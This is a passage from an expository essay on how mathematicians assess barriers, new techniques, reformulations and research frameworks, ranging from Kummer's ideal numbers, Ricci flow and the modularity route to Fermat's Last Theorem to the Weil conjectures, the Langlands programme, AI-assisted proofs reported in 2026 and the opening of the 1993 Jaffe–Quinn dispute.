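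The objection to barriers is that they may mainly scare people off. Fortnow concluded in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) that there was no viable approach and that neither people nor machines would find a proof in his lifetime. He pointed out that a proof has to rule out even absurd algorithms, such as one that looks for large groups of friends by comparing certain numbers calculated from the network at prime positions. Several readers thought he was too gloomy. One replied that Turing had ruled out infinitely many algorithms with a short argument, but another answered that it is much easier to show that no algorithm works than to show that no fast one does.

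Fortnow's own research supports the objection better than his readers did. His 1988 oracle could easily have persuaded people that the problems it concerned had no interactive proofs, but about a year later he helped to prove that they did. The oracle was correct, but it only excluded relativizing proofs. People also tend to remember a barrier as covering more than it does. Diagonalization is the standard example of a method that cannot settle P versus NP, yet Williams needed it, and so did the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Baker, Gill and Solovay excluded only diagonalization that is not combined with a non-relativizing technique.

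It is hard to know how much work barriers have prevented, since people who never tried a problem don't publish papers on it. Barriers have not deterred AI companies, though. 新智元 reports Aaronson as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to settle P versus NP with their strongest internal models, but had not yet succeeded. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours on 28 November of results too dangerous to publish, but Fortnow still described the problem as open on 3 December. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96 after the VP ≠ VNP result.

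## New techniques and reformulations

A barrier result shows that a problem needs a new method, and mathematicians then have to judge the proposed methods. The best evidence for a technique is that it works on problems its inventor did not have in mind, but such evidence can take decades to appear. Mathematicians recognised the value of Ernst Kummer's ideal numbers and Richard Hamilton's Ricci flow much sooner.

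### Kummer's ideal numbers

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy x<sup>n</sup> + y<sup>n</sup> = z<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed a proof in the 1630s, but nobody published one until the 1990s. Lemmermeyer (2011), in *Jacobi and Kummer's Ideal Numbers*, disputes the account, found in many books, that the German number theorist Kummer invented ideal numbers to prove the theorem. Lemmermeyer argues that it played no decisive part in Kummer's work before March 1847, a year after Kummer had announced his theory. Kummer mainly wanted to find reciprocity laws, which are rules for deciding whether one prime leaves the same remainder as some square, cube or higher power on division by another. The mathematician Ila Varma quotes him calling these laws the "pinnacle" of number theory and Fermat's theorem a "curiosity".

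Kummer worked with numbers made from whole numbers and a complex solution α of the equation α<sup>λ</sup> = 1, where λ is a prime. When λ is 23 or larger, some of these numbers can be factored in more than one way. The same thing happens in a simpler system, the numbers a + b√−5 with a and b whole. There, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits any further. Kummer treated such factors as products of "ideal" factors that lie outside the system. If 2 = P × P, 3 = Q × R, 1 + √−5 = P × Q and 1 − √−5 = P × R, both factorizations of 6 become P × P × Q × R.

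Kummer defined an ideal factor by a test for divisibility. For example, Q, an ideal factor of 3, divides a + b√−5 if replacing √−5 with −1 gives a multiple of 3. The replacement is legitimate because (−1)<sup>2</sup> and −5 leave the same remainder on division by 3. Under this test, 1 + √−5 becomes 0 and passes, while 1 − √−5 becomes 2 and fails. A product passes only if one of its factors does, which is the property of primes that he wanted to recover. Lemmermeyer traces these replacements to lectures that Carl Jacobi gave in 1836 and 1837. Chemla (2023), in *Fragments of a History of the Concept of Ideal*, traces the name to geometers who spoke of the "ideal" chord common to two circles that do not meet.

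Within about a year of announcing his theory of ideal numbers, Kummer had used it on Fermat's theorem. If x<sup>λ</sup> + y<sup>λ</sup> = z<sup>λ</sup>, the left side splits into x + y, x + αy, x + α<sup>2</sup>y and so on. If factorisation were unique, each of these factors would have to be almost a perfect λ-th power, which would lead to a contradiction. Gabriel Lamé had just presented a proof to the French Academy that assumed unique factorisation. Kummer wrote to Paris that it fails in general but that ideal numbers restore it. On 2 April 1847 he told Leopold Kronecker that his own proof was three days old. It covers every odd prime exponent below 100 except 37, 59 and 67.

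According to Edwards (1975), *The background of Kummer's proof of Fermat's last theorem for regular primes*, the theory behind Kummer's 1847 proof contained a serious flaw that went uncorrected for ten years. The Academy gave Kummer its Grand Prize in 1857, although the general theorem was still unproved. Specialists were slow to see how far his theory reached. Lemmermeyer suggests that they saw little value in ideal numbers for systems like a + b√−5 because Carl Friedrich Gauss's older theory already dealt with those. In 1871 Richard Dedekind replaced ideal numbers with sets of ordinary numbers, now called ideals. This extended the method to every system of algebraic numbers, and algebraic number theory grew from it.

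### Hamilton's Ricci flow

In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether a three-dimensional space must be a three-dimensional sphere, perhaps a stretched or dented one, if it is finite, has no edge, and every loop in it can shrink to a point. The Poincaré conjecture is that it must. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional example of a space with these properties. The surface of a doughnut is also finite and has no edge, but a loop around its hole cannot shrink to a point.

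In 1982 Hamilton introduced the Ricci flow, given by the equation ∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g), where g is the rule for measuring distances in a space and Ric(g) is its Ricci curvature, an average of how strongly the space curves in each direction. The space contracts where this curvature is positive and expands where it is negative, so irregularities tend to even out, as differences in temperature do. Hamilton proved that if the Ricci curvature starts out positive everywhere, the flow makes the space perfectly round. This settled the Poincaré conjecture for all such spaces, but nobody knew how to show that every space whose loops can all be shrunk to a point can be given positive Ricci curvature.

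Without that assumption, the flow can pinch a space apart. A three-dimensional sphere of radius r shrinks to nothing at time r<sup>2</sup>/4, and a long neck of radius r pinches off at r<sup>2</sup>/2. If a neck of radius 1 joins two bulbs of radius 10, it pinches off at about time 0.5, when the bulbs would have lasted until about 25. In the 1990s Hamilton proposed stopping the flow just before the pinch, cutting the neck, capping the ends and starting again. He could not rule out a cigar-shaped breakdown that would have made the surgery fail. Grigori Perelman ruled it out in 2002 and finished the proof, which other geometers took several years to check.

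Geometers recognised Hamilton's work on the Ricci flow before Perelman built on it. The American Mathematical Society awarded Hamilton its Veblen Prize for this work in 1996. When Perelman turned down the Clay Institute's million-dollar prize in 2010, he said that Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own. The flow has also proved useful on other problems. In 2007 Simon Brendle and Richard Schoen used it to prove that a space of any dimension is smoothly equivalent to a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point and, at each point, the curvature is positive and varies by a factor of less than four.

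Kummer and Hamilton each proved a strong theorem early on, under an assumption (regular primes for Kummer, positive curvature for Hamilton) that marked where the method stopped working. Specialists could therefore see what the technique did and what was still missing. But these are two famous successes, and many other techniques must have produced one good theorem and nothing more. It is much harder to find out how specialists rated those when they were new.

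### From Fermat to modularity

A reformulation is useful if it lets mathematicians use tools that could not be applied to the original conjecture. The best-known example concerns Fermat's Last Theorem.

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, such as y<sup>2</sup> + y = x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup>. Instead of solving this exactly, one can look for pairs of remainders that satisfy it on division by a prime p. For p = 2, 3, 5 and 7 there are 4, 4, 4 and 9 such pairs, and subtracting these from p gives −2, −1, 1 and −2. Now take the infinite product

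q × (1 − q)<sup>2</sup>(1 − q<sup>2</sup>)<sup>2</sup>(1 − q<sup>3</sup>)<sup>2</sup>… × (1 − q<sup>11</sup>)<sup>2</sup>(1 − q<sup>22</sup>)<sup>2</sup>(1 − q<sup>33</sup>)<sup>2</sup>…

and multiply it out. It begins q − 2q<sup>2</sup> − q<sup>3</sup> + 2q<sup>4</sup> + q<sup>5</sup> + 2q<sup>6</sup> − 2q<sup>7</sup>, and the coefficients of q<sup>2</sup>, q<sup>3</sup>, q<sup>5</sup> and q<sup>7</sup> are the same four numbers. The match continues for every prime. The product is a modular form, a function with so many symmetries that few exist, and each has a whole number called its level, here 11. The modularity conjecture, which grew out of work by Yutaka Taniyama, Goro Shimura and André Weil in the 1950s and 1960s, was that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients has a matching modular form. It is part of a much larger scheme of conjectures about such matches.

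In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey connected the modularity conjecture to Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose that a<sup>p</sup> + b<sup>p</sup> = c<sup>p</sup> for some prime p of at least 5. Frey considered the curve y<sup>2</sup> = x(x − a<sup>p</sup>)(x + b<sup>p</sup>). The right side is zero at 0, a<sup>p</sup> and −b<sup>p</sup>, and the differences between these are a<sup>p</sup>, b<sup>p</sup> and c<sup>p</sup>. The curve's discriminant, a number calculated from these differences, is therefore 16(abc)<sup>2p</sup>, which is unusually close to a perfect p-th power. Frey thought that such a curve could not be modular, but his argument was incomplete. Jean-Pierre Serre formulated exactly what would complete it, and Kenneth Ribet proved this in 1986.

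Ribet's proof works by lowering the level of a modular form. If Frey's curve were modular, its level would be the product of the distinct primes that divide abc. Because each odd prime in the level divides the curve's discriminant a multiple of p times, where p is the exponent in Fermat's equation, Ribet could remove these primes one by one and still have a modular form whose coefficients agree with the curve's up to multiples of p. The process ends at level 2, where no modular form of the required type exists. So if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, Frey's curve would be an elliptic curve that is not modular.

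Most specialists now had a much better reason to believe Fermat's theorem, but not all of them thought anyone could prove it. Ribet later said he had been among the great majority who considered the modularity conjecture completely inaccessible. Andrew Wiles disagreed and began work on the conjecture when he heard of Ribet's result. By 1994 he had proved enough of it, partly with Richard Taylor, to cover Frey's curves.

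Wiles could work with elliptic curves, which anyone can write down and check for a matching modular form, whereas Fermat's equation has no solutions to examine. Shimura had already proved the modularity conjecture for a special family of curves. Wiles started from a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell, which gave a weak form of modularity, up to multiples of 3, for nearly every curve.

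### Equivalents of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. Mathematicians collected statements equivalent to it for most of a century, and one of the most elementary concerns divisors. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, so that σ(6) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the hypothesis is true exactly when

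σ(n) < e<sup>γ</sup> n log log n

for every n above 5,040, where γ is about 0.5772 and e<sup>γ</sup> about 1.781. The divisors of 5,040 add up to 19,344, which is above the bound of about 19,237. Those of 10,080 add up to 39,312, below its bound of about 39,878. There are 26 known exceptions, according to *Robin's inequality for 20-free integers* (2018), and 5,040 is the largest.

Any single case of Robin's inequality can be checked with school arithmetic, but the inequality is no easier to prove than the Riemann hypothesis. The ratio σ(n)/n is largest when n is a multiple of all the small primes, and it is always less than the product of p/(p − 1) over the primes dividing n. Franz Mertens showed in 1874 that this product, taken over all the primes up to x, is about e<sup>γ</sup> log x. If n is built from these primes so that σ(n)/n is as large as possible for its size, log n is about x,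 so the product is about e<sup>γ</sup> log log n, which is Robin's bound. Whether the inequality holds in these hard cases therefore depends on slight irregularities in the number of primes up to about log n, and the Riemann hypothesis is about those irregularities.

Number theorists proved Robin's inequality for many kinds of number. Choie, Lichiardopol and colleagues, in *On Robin's criterion for the Riemann Hypothesis*, reduced it to multiples of fifth powers greater than 1. Axler (2021), in *On Robin's inequality*, reduced it further to multiples of 21st powers greater than 1, the smallest of which is 2,097,152. Extending this to any higher power would still leave infinitely many numbers, including those with the largest divisor sums for their size. In September 2026, Mishra and Sarkar (2026), in *A finite arithmetic form of Robin's inequality*, added a stricter inequality that is also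 equivalent to the hypothesis. Both inequalities became theorems two months later, as consequences of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

One reformulation of the Riemann hypothesis gave a numerical measure of progress. The hypothesis holds exactly when the de Bruijn–Newman constant Λ is at most 0. The upper bound on Λ fell from 0.5 in 1950 to 0.22 in 2019 and 0.2 in 2021, and *A new ceiling for Λ* (Gomila, 2026) lowered it to 0.1787854 in August. These proofs relied on computer checks of the hypothesis for all zeros up to some height, so the falling bound partly reflected the growth of computing power. The November proof used a different method and lowered the bound to 0 in one step.

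Robin's inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so a mathematician risks nothing by switching to it, but gains only if some method works better on divisor sums than on zeros of the zeta function. The modularity conjecture is much stronger than Fermat's Last Theorem, and in principle it could have been false with Fermat's theorem still true. Wiles accepted that risk, and in return he could use the examples, special cases and partly developed theory of modularity. A more general statement can be easier to prove, so logical strength is a poor guide to difficulty.

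### A breakthrough that was not one

The usefulness of new tools is an imperfect criterion too, as a case from 2019 illustrates. In 1927 George Pólya proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when all of a family of polynomials, called Jensen polynomials, have only real zeros. They are built from the power series of a version of the zeta function around its centre of symmetry. For each d and n there is a polynomial of degree d, whose coefficients are d + 1 consecutive coefficients of the series, starting from the n-th, each multiplied by a binomial coefficient.

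Griffin, Ono and colleagues (2019), in *Jensen polynomials for the Riemann zeta function and other sequences*, proved that for each degree d, the Jensen polynomial with shift n has only real roots for all but finitely many n. This looked like a great deal of progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to the same property holding for every d and n. Enrico Bombieri, a Fields medallist and an authority on the hypothesis, subtitled his commentary "from old conjectures to a major breakthrough" (cited in *Jensen Polynomials for the Riemann Xi Function*, 2019).

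In *Jensen polynomials are not a viable route to proving the Riemann Hypothesis*, Farmer (2020) found the theorem surprising and interesting but saw no connection with the hypothesis. Increasing n corresponds to differentiating the function, and for a large class of functions repeated differentiation moves the zeros onto the real line wherever they started. As an example, Farmer took the cosine function, whose zeros are all real, and moved four of them to ±10 ± i. The counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis is false for the modified function, but the zeros of its first derivative are all real. The Jensen polynomials for large n therefore look the same whether the hypothesis is true or false.

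That leaves the polynomials with n = 0, which do contain the information, but only at high degree. Farmer called the approach "the distracting beauty of a scenic route". For his altered cosine, the misplaced zeros first affect the Jensen polynomials at degree 119, whereas they affect the ordinary Taylor polynomials, which cut off the power series, by degree 20. When he moved zeros near 60 instead, the degrees were 4,243 for the Jensen polynomials and 175 for the Taylor polynomials.

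Farmer's argument resembles the oracle test for P versus NP. If a method gives the same answer for a function that violates the hypothesis, it cannot prove the hypothesis by itself. Ribet's argument does not have this weakness, because it uses the p-th powers in Fermat's equation at the decisive step. Specialists could have applied this test to the 2019 theorem on the day it appeared, since several of the results on differentiation that Farmer relied on were already in print.

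### The equivalent that worked

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude also starts from a reformulation. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the proof deduces the hypothesis mainly from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, with no need for a lower bound. Roughly, a zero with real part β greater than 1/2 would make the sum oscillate in both directions by about x<sup>β</sup>, so it would eventually exceed an upper bound close to √x.

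This looks much like the equivalents that had produced no progress. If the hypothesis is true, the sum for the zeta function stays within about 0.046√x of a constant, which is a stronger bound than the ceiling requires. Number theorists already knew other one-sided criteria. *The centre of mass of the primes* (2026) describes one that Pintz asserted and Johnston proved: the hypothesis is true exactly when the usual estimate for the number of primes up to t is too high on average over every range starting at 2.

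Alpöge and Claude, by contrast, had a way to prove the bound. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they combined the sum with related ones in a way that let them apply tools from the theory of modular forms and their generalisations. Nearly all the difficulty is in that step. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from a one-sided average over primes, but does not prove the hard arithmetic estimate. In 2025 a specialist would have had little reason to rank a one-sided criterion above Robin's inequality, because nobody yet had the tools to make either useful.

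## Frameworks built from conjectures

Some conjectures belong to a framework, a connected set of definitions and conjectures. Mathematicians may work within a framework for decades before anyone proves its central statements. Until then, they have to judge it by what it explains and what people manage to do with it. Two examples are André Weil's conjectures, from 1949, and those Robert Langlands began setting out in 1967. Geometers had proved all of Weil's by 1974, but most of Langlands's remain unproved.

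### A formula for counting solutions

Weil's conjectures are about how many solutions polynomial equations have in finite number systems. The simplest such system has only 0 and 1, the remainders on division by 2. There is also exactly one system with 4 elements in which one can add, multiply and divide, one with 8, and so on for every power of 2. (Remainders on division by 4 will not do, because 2 × 2 leaves 0.) In the system with two elements, the elliptic curve y<sup>2</sup> + y = x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup> has 4 solutions. Geometers add a "point at infinity" to complete the curve, which makes 5. The total in the system with 2<sup>n</sup> elements is then

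2<sup>n</sup> + 1 − α<sup>n</sup> − β<sup>n</sup>,

where α and β are two fixed complex numbers whose product is 2. Since the total is 5 when n = 1, their sum must be −2, so they are −1 + i and −1 − i. For 2, 4, 8 and 16 elements the formula gives 5, 5, 5 and 25. One count is therefore enough to determine all the others.

Both α and β have absolute value √2, so the total never differs from 2<sup>n</sup> + 1 by more than 2√(2<sup>n</sup>). With 16 elements the total is 25, which differs from 17 by 8, the most the bound allows. This bound is the curve's version of the Riemann hypothesis. The formula has one term of size 1, two of size 2<sup>n/2</sup> and one of size 2<sup>n</sup>. The complex solutions of the same equation form the surface of a doughnut, which has one piece, two independent loops and one hollow inside. The numbers 1, 2 and 1 appear both in the shape and in the counting formula,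 although the finite systems have no obvious connection with shapes.

Weil had proved all this for curves. In 1949 he conjectured that similar formulas hold for equations in any number of variables, provided the solutions form a smooth, complete shape. He worked out a further family of examples, equations involving sums of powers of the variables, and they fit the conjecture. This was little evidence for such a general claim, but geometers took it seriously because the pattern was so unexpected.

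The conjectures also suggested what a proof would need. The topologist Solomon Lefschetz had already proved a theorem that counts the points a map leaves fixed by adding up the map's effects on the holes of each dimension. In a finite system with p elements, the solutions are exactly the points that stay fixed when one raises every coordinate to the p-th power. If geometers had a theory of holes (a cohomology theory) for these systems, Weil's formula would follow from Lefschetz's theorem. Nobody had such a theory, but geometers could now list the properties it must have. In the 1960s, Alexander Grothendieck, Michael Artin and others built étale cohomology to have those properties.

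Bernard Dwork had meanwhile proved in 1960 that a formula of this kind always exists. His proof used no theory of holes, so the new theory was not needed for that part of Weil's conjectures. Grothendieck's group proved Dwork's result again by their own method, along with the connection with holes and a symmetry between the terms. Pierre Deligne published his proof of the bound on the sizes in 1974. It also settled Srinivasa Ramanujan's 1916 conjecture that, in a particular modular form, the coefficient of q<sup>p</sup>, for p prime, is never larger than 2p<sup>11/2</sup> in absolute value. For p = 2 the coefficient is −24 and the limit is about 90.5.

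### What became of motives

Étale cohomology is a family of theories, one for each prime ℓ other than p, and topologists have their own theories for shapes over the complex numbers. When two of these theories apply to the same shape, they give the same number of holes. Grothendieck thought this agreement must have a common source. He proposed that shapes break up into basic pieces, which he called motives, and that each theory describes the same pieces in a different way.

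To make this precise, Grothendieck formulated the standard conjectures, which *Incidence equivalence, a survey* (2026) dates to around 1964. One of them, the Lefschetz conjecture, is that a certain operation matching holes of low dimension with holes of high dimension comes from a shape defined by polynomial equations. Another, the conjecture of Hodge type, is that certain products of such shapes always have a definite sign. If he had proved them, the last of Weil's conjectures would have followed by much the same argument that Weil used for curves.

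Sixty years later, mathematicians are still proving special cases of the standard conjectures. Over the complex numbers, the conjecture of Hodge type is true, and *The Lefschetz standard conjectures for 4d-dimensional Kummer-type hyper-Kaehler varieties* (2025) explains that the Lefschetz conjecture would therefore imply the other standard conjectures. Over finite fields, Giuseppe Ancona proved the conjecture of Hodge type in 2021 for abelian varieties (higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves) of dimension four. *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds* (2026) combines his theorem with a newer one by Broe. *An explicit form of the standard conjecture of Hodge type* (2026) deals with Hermitian varieties, another special family.

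The theory of motives has progressed much further than the conjectures that Grothendieck wanted to base it on. Vladimir Voevodsky built a workable substitute for part of the theory without proving the standard conjectures, used it to prove an important conjecture of John Milnor's, and won a Fields Medal in 2002. Mathematicians also use the unproved parts as a guide to what is likely to be true. In the essay where he compared the Langlands programme to the periodic table, Calegari gives the example of ζ(3), the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …, which is about 1.202. Leonhard Euler had found that the corresponding sum of squares is π<sup>2</sup>/6, and as a teenager Calegari hoped to find a similar formula that Euler had missed. Grothendieck's conjectures about motives imply that no such formula exists, because ζ(3) and π should not together satisfy any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.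 By 1978, mathematicians had proved only that ζ(3) is not a fraction. Calegari calls that fact a "mere shadow" of the interesting problem, and finds the conjectural explanation completely satisfying.

### The letter to Weil

Langlands was 30 when he wrote to Weil in January 1967. He asked Weil to read the letter as speculation, and added that if Weil was unwilling to, he surely had a waste basket handy.

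He started from an old kind of rule. The equation x<sup>2</sup> + 1 = 0 has two solutions modulo a prime p if p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, as 5 and 13 do, and none if p leaves remainder 3. By the 1930s number theorists had a complete theory, called class field theory, of when the remainder of p determines the number of solutions. It does not for most equations, including y<sup>2</sup> + y = x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup>. The modular form that Andrew Wiles's theorem attaches to such a curve gives the number of solutions modulo p.

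A reader can check the first few cases by hand. Modulo 2, both sides of the equation are always 0, so all 4 pairs (x, y) are solutions. Modulo 3, the left side is 0, 2, 0 for y = 0, 1, 2, and the right side is 0, 0, 1 for x = 0, 1, 2. They agree only when both are 0, which happens for 2 × 2 = 4 pairs. Modulo 5, the left side is 0, 2, 1, 2, 0 and the right side is 0, 0, 4, 3, 3, so there are again 4 solutions. Subtracting 4 from 2, 3 and 5 gives −2, −1 and 1. These are the coefficients of q<sup>2</sup>, q<sup>3</sup> and q<sup>5</sup> in the curve's modular form, and they can be found without counting solutions.

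Langlands's central claim is that such matches exist far beyond elliptic curves. They pair numbers like α and β, which describe how many solutions an equation has modulo each prime, with automorphic forms, which generalise modular forms to larger groups of symmetries. The claim that these numbers always come from automorphic forms is called reciprocity.

The other main claim, functoriality, is that operations on the first side have counterparts on the second. For each prime p that does not divide the level, a modular form like this one has two numbers α and β whose sum is the coefficient of q<sup>p</sup> and whose product is p. The combination α<sup>2</sup> + αβ + β<sup>2</sup> equals the square of the coefficient, minus p, which gives 2, −2 and −4 for p = 2, 3 and 5. If functoriality holds, these numbers also come from an automorphic form, with a larger group of symmetries than the original.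 Stephen Gelbart and Hervé Jacquet proved this in 1978. The same should hold for α<sup>3</sup> + α<sup>2</sup>β + αβ<sup>2</sup> + β<sup>3</sup> and for every higher power. James Newton and Jack Thorne finished the proof for modular forms in 2021.

### What people have proved

Mathematicians have proved a lot for a research programme that is nearly sixty years old, though the results are scattered. The simplest case, class field theory, was already known when the programme began. By 2001 four mathematicians had completed the proof of reciprocity for elliptic curves with rational coefficients, extending Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Vladimir Drinfeld and Laurent Lafforgue each won a Fields Medal after proving reciprocity for number systems in which polynomials over a finite field take the place of whole numbers. Around 2000 Michael Harris and Richard Taylor, and separately Guy Henniart,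 proved a version that deals with one prime at a time.

Langlands also needed a family of identities to compare automorphic forms with different symmetries. He expected proving them to be routine and called them the fundamental lemma. They delayed work for decades, until Ngô Bảo Châu proved them in 2008 using geometry that mathematical physicists had been using. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *The Langlands Program, Part I* names Ngô and Wiles as prize winners whose work depends crucially on Langlands's ideas.

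The general statements remain out of reach. Calegari, a specialist in the subject, wrote on 1 November 2026 that OpenAI's release of more than 700 papers the month before had made "barely a dent" in functoriality and reciprocity. But according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), one of the papers concerns the case at the prime 2 of a conjecture by Jean-Marc Fontaine and Barry Mazur, which belongs to the reciprocity side of the programme. OpenAI's model used that paper in its proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. David Hilbert had asked in 1900 for such an algorithm for whole-number solutions.

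### The geometric version

In the 1980s Drinfeld and others began to translate the programme into geometry, replacing primes with the points of a surface and automorphic forms with certain systems of differential equations. Ben-Zvi (2026), in *What is the Geometric Langlands Correspondence about?*, explains the aim by comparison with Fourier analysis, which breaks a sound into pure frequencies. Fourier analysis works because the symmetries commute: shifting a sound by one second and then by two gives the same result as shifting it by two and then by one. Most groups of symmetries do not commute. For example, rotating a book about two different axes can give a different result if the order is reversed. The geometric Langlands correspondence is a way to split differential equations into analogues of pure frequencies when the symmetries do not commute, and a dual group of symmetries determines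 the list of these analogues.

In 2024 Dennis Gaitsgory, Sam Raskin and seven colleagues proved the main conjecture (the unramified case, where the differential equations are not allowed to break down anywhere on the surface). The first paper, *Proof of the geometric Langlands conjecture I* (Gaitsgory and Raskin, 2024), constructs the correspondence in one direction and shows that several versions of the conjecture are equivalent. The whole proof takes thousands of pages and relies on about twenty years of Gaitsgory's earlier work.

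Experts received the proof warmly. Alexander Beilinson, who helped formulate the conjecture, called it "beautiful mathematics, the best of its kind", as IFLScience reports, and Gaitsgory won the Breakthrough Prize in 2025. Ben-Zvi told New Scientist that mathematicians now had a complete understanding of one corner of the programme for the first time. In the same article, Raskin called the proof a kind of validation of the whole programme. That seems right only in a weak sense. The proof makes it more likely that Langlands's picture is coherent, because all of its complications fit together in one setting, but differential equations on a surface are very different from whole numbers. Gaitsgory and Raskin have since extended part of the result to positive characteristic, which is closer to the finite systems that number theorists use. *Gross–Prasad conjecture in geometric Langlands* (2026)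 studies a geometric version of a question that number theorists had asked about automorphic forms.

### Evidence short of proof

Special cases are the most common evidence for a framework, but they are less convincing than they look because people prove the cases their methods can reach, and those may have properties that the general case lacks. Special cases are stronger evidence when they come from different areas and are proved in different ways. In the Langlands programme, the known cases include elliptic curves, differential equations and number systems built from polynomials, and the proofs have rather little in common.

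Confirmed predictions count for more if nobody would otherwise have expected them. Around 1963 Mikio Sato noticed a pattern in computed tables of elliptic curves, and John Tate independently arrived at the same conjecture on theoretical grounds. For most curves, including y<sup>2</sup> + y = x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup>, the coefficients divided by 2√p should follow a semicircular distribution between −1 and 1. About 61 per cent of primes should then have a coefficient smaller than √p in absolute value. The conjecture is older than Langlands's letter, so it hardly counts as his prediction. But it follows if one can raise α and β to every power, as functoriality requires. By 2010 Taylor and several colleagues had proved the conjecture for curves like this one, using a weaker form of the statement about powers.

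Frameworks also gain credit by connecting subjects whose specialists had no reason to talk to each other. Ben-Zvi describes number theorists and physicists as having explored the same elephant separately. Physicists had studied a duality that exchanges electricity and magnetism, and in 2007 Anton Kapustin and Edward Witten used it to derive much of the geometric correspondence. In mirror symmetry, too, physicists' ideas led mathematicians to geometric facts they had not suspected.

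The hardest evidence to measure is whether a framework keeps raising good questions. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem began from a case of reciprocity that Langlands and Tunnell had proved without Fermat in mind. If a framework suggests problems ranging in difficulty from a thesis to a life's work, many people can contribute usefully even if its main conjecture stays open.

### Lakatos's test

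In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge scientific research programmes. In his account, scientists protect a core of central assumptions and adjust the surrounding ones when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. In the 1840s, for example, astronomers kept Newton's laws when Uranus strayed from its expected path. They supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune. A programme is degenerating if its supporters only patch it to fit facts that others have discovered.

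The Langlands programme has also had to account for an anomaly, as Newtonian astronomy did with the orbit of Uranus. Specialists expected Ramanujan's bound to hold for a very wide class of automorphic forms, but in 1979 Roger Howe and Ilya Piatetski-Shapiro found forms that violate it. James Arthur then proposed a description of all the exceptions, which also predicted how automorphic forms with different symmetries are related. In a 2013 book he worked this out for two large families of symmetry groups. By Lakatos's standard this is progress, because Arthur's proposal has much more content than the claim it replaced.

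In other respects the test fits mathematics badly. Astronomers learned something from finding Neptune that they could not have learned by calculation alone, but mathematicians learn almost nothing from checking a match for another million primes or finding more twin primes. Lakatos also thought scientists should leave a programme when a rival explains more, but the Langlands programme has no rival. The test also handles the standard conjectures poorly. Nobody has refuted them or had to patch them, but general progress on them has been very slow, while the idea of motives has continued to lead to theorems. The test doesn't help when specialists disagree about whether a framework's main results have been proved, as they do about Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture.

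A mathematical programme can also end by succeeding, whereas a scientific theory always remains open to further experiments. Calegari's example is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme for it in 1972 and declared it finished in 1983, though one gap in the proof took two more decades to close. Calegari calls the result a huge success but in one way a failure, because much of the interest in the subject faded once the famous problem was solved, even though good questions remained.

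### Decades of talent

Critics of large frameworks can say that they absorb talented people for decades without solving the problems that inspired them. Langlands wanted a general reciprocity law, and mathematicians still do not have one. Ben-Zvi himself says that the geometric theorem has relatively few easily stated immediate consequences. The Riemann hypothesis is a more painful example. After Deligne proved its counterpart over finite fields, some number theorists spent years looking for a geometry of the whole numbers in which a similar proof would work, but the proof of November 2026 took a different route.

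Defenders can point out that the same proof relied on modular forms and their generalisations, the objects on one side of Langlands's correspondence. They can also point to Fermat's Last Theorem, Ramanujan's bound and the semicircle, results that mathematicians outside the programme had wanted for their own reasons. Calegari goes further and rejects the idea that the original problems are the goal. He thinks mathematicians call a problem central because it marks a natural boundary of what they understand, and solving it lets them explore what lies beyond.

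Calegari's argument is the weaker of the two replies because people could use it to defend any framework, however sterile. The theorems that outsiders wanted are better evidence, but they support the number-theoretic side of the Langlands programme much more strongly than the geometric side, where most of the applications are still to come. Both replies leave out what the same people would have done otherwise, which nobody can know.

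Outsiders are not well placed to judge the Langlands programme. In Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math's Mysterious Langlands Program Really About?* (2026), Natalie Wolchover says she asked several experts whether a typical participant at the latest International Congress of Mathematicians would understand the programme reasonably well or have no idea what it is. Ben-Zvi thought the second more likely. Hundreds of people have worked on the programme, and most of those who can judge whether it deserved their effort are people who chose to work on it.

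## Credit for mathematics without proof: the dispute of 1993 and 1994

Mathematicians accept that the Langlands programme consists largely of unproved statements, because Langlands presented them as speculation. In July 1993 the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* published *Theoretical Mathematics*, an article about people who are less clear about which of their statements are speculation. In it, Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist at Harvard, and Frank Quinn, a topologist at Virginia Tech, asked how mathematicians should publish work without proofs and who should get the credit when somebody proves it later.

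### Proof as the mathematician's experiment

Jaffe and Quinn divided mathematical research into two stages. People first guess what is true and sketch reasons for it, then correct and confirm their guesses through proof. Jaffe and Quinn called the guessing stage "theoretical mathematics", after theoretical physics, and compared proofs to experiments because both show which speculations are right and often lead to unexpected discoveries.

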